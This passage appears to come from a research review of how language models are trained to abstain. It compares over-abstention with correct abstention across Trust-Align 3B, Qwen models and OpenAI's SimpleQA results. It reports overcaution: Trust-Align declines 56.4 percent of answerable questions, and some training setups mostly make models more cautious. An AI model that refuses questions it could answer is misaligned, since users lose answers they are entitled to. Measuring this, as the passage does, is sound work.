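Developers usually test a method on questions similar to its training data, which can hide excessive caution on other kinds of questions. Thakur and colleagues ran a more independent test by trying existing fine-tuned models on their Minecraft questions. One of these models, Trust-Align 3B, was trained to answer from supplied documents and to decline when the documents don't support an answer. It correctly abstained on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for its base model.

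However, Trust-Align attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, which gave it an over-abstention rate of 56.4 percent and a separation of 33 points. Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, reached a separation of 62 points on the same benchmark with reasoning on and five passages in its prompt. A user who looked only at correct abstention would choose Trust-Align and lose more than half of the answers that the documents could support.

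By this standard, the abstention prompt and the single-problem training in *AbstentionOPSD* do well on missing premises, with separations of 74 and 83 points in Qwen3-4B, mainly by making the model act on gaps it already detects. Judge-Then-Solve also raised the share of gaps its 14B model detected, and the moderate penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy* taught a 1.7B model to tell hard puzzles from easy ones. Removing the penalty for needless abstention, setting a very high penalty for errors, or filling half the training set with unanswerable questions mostly just made models more cautious.

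None of these experiments shows a small model learning to decline obscure factual questions while still answering the ones it knows. Results from commercial models suggest that this is possible. In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small reasoning models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

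gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the questions, while o4-mini abstained on almost none. It gave 2 percentage points fewer correct answers than o4-mini and 49 points fewer wrong ones, so it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. Had it declined half of the questions at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers. Both models reason before they answer, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the difference in how often they abstained. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which changes in training produced it.
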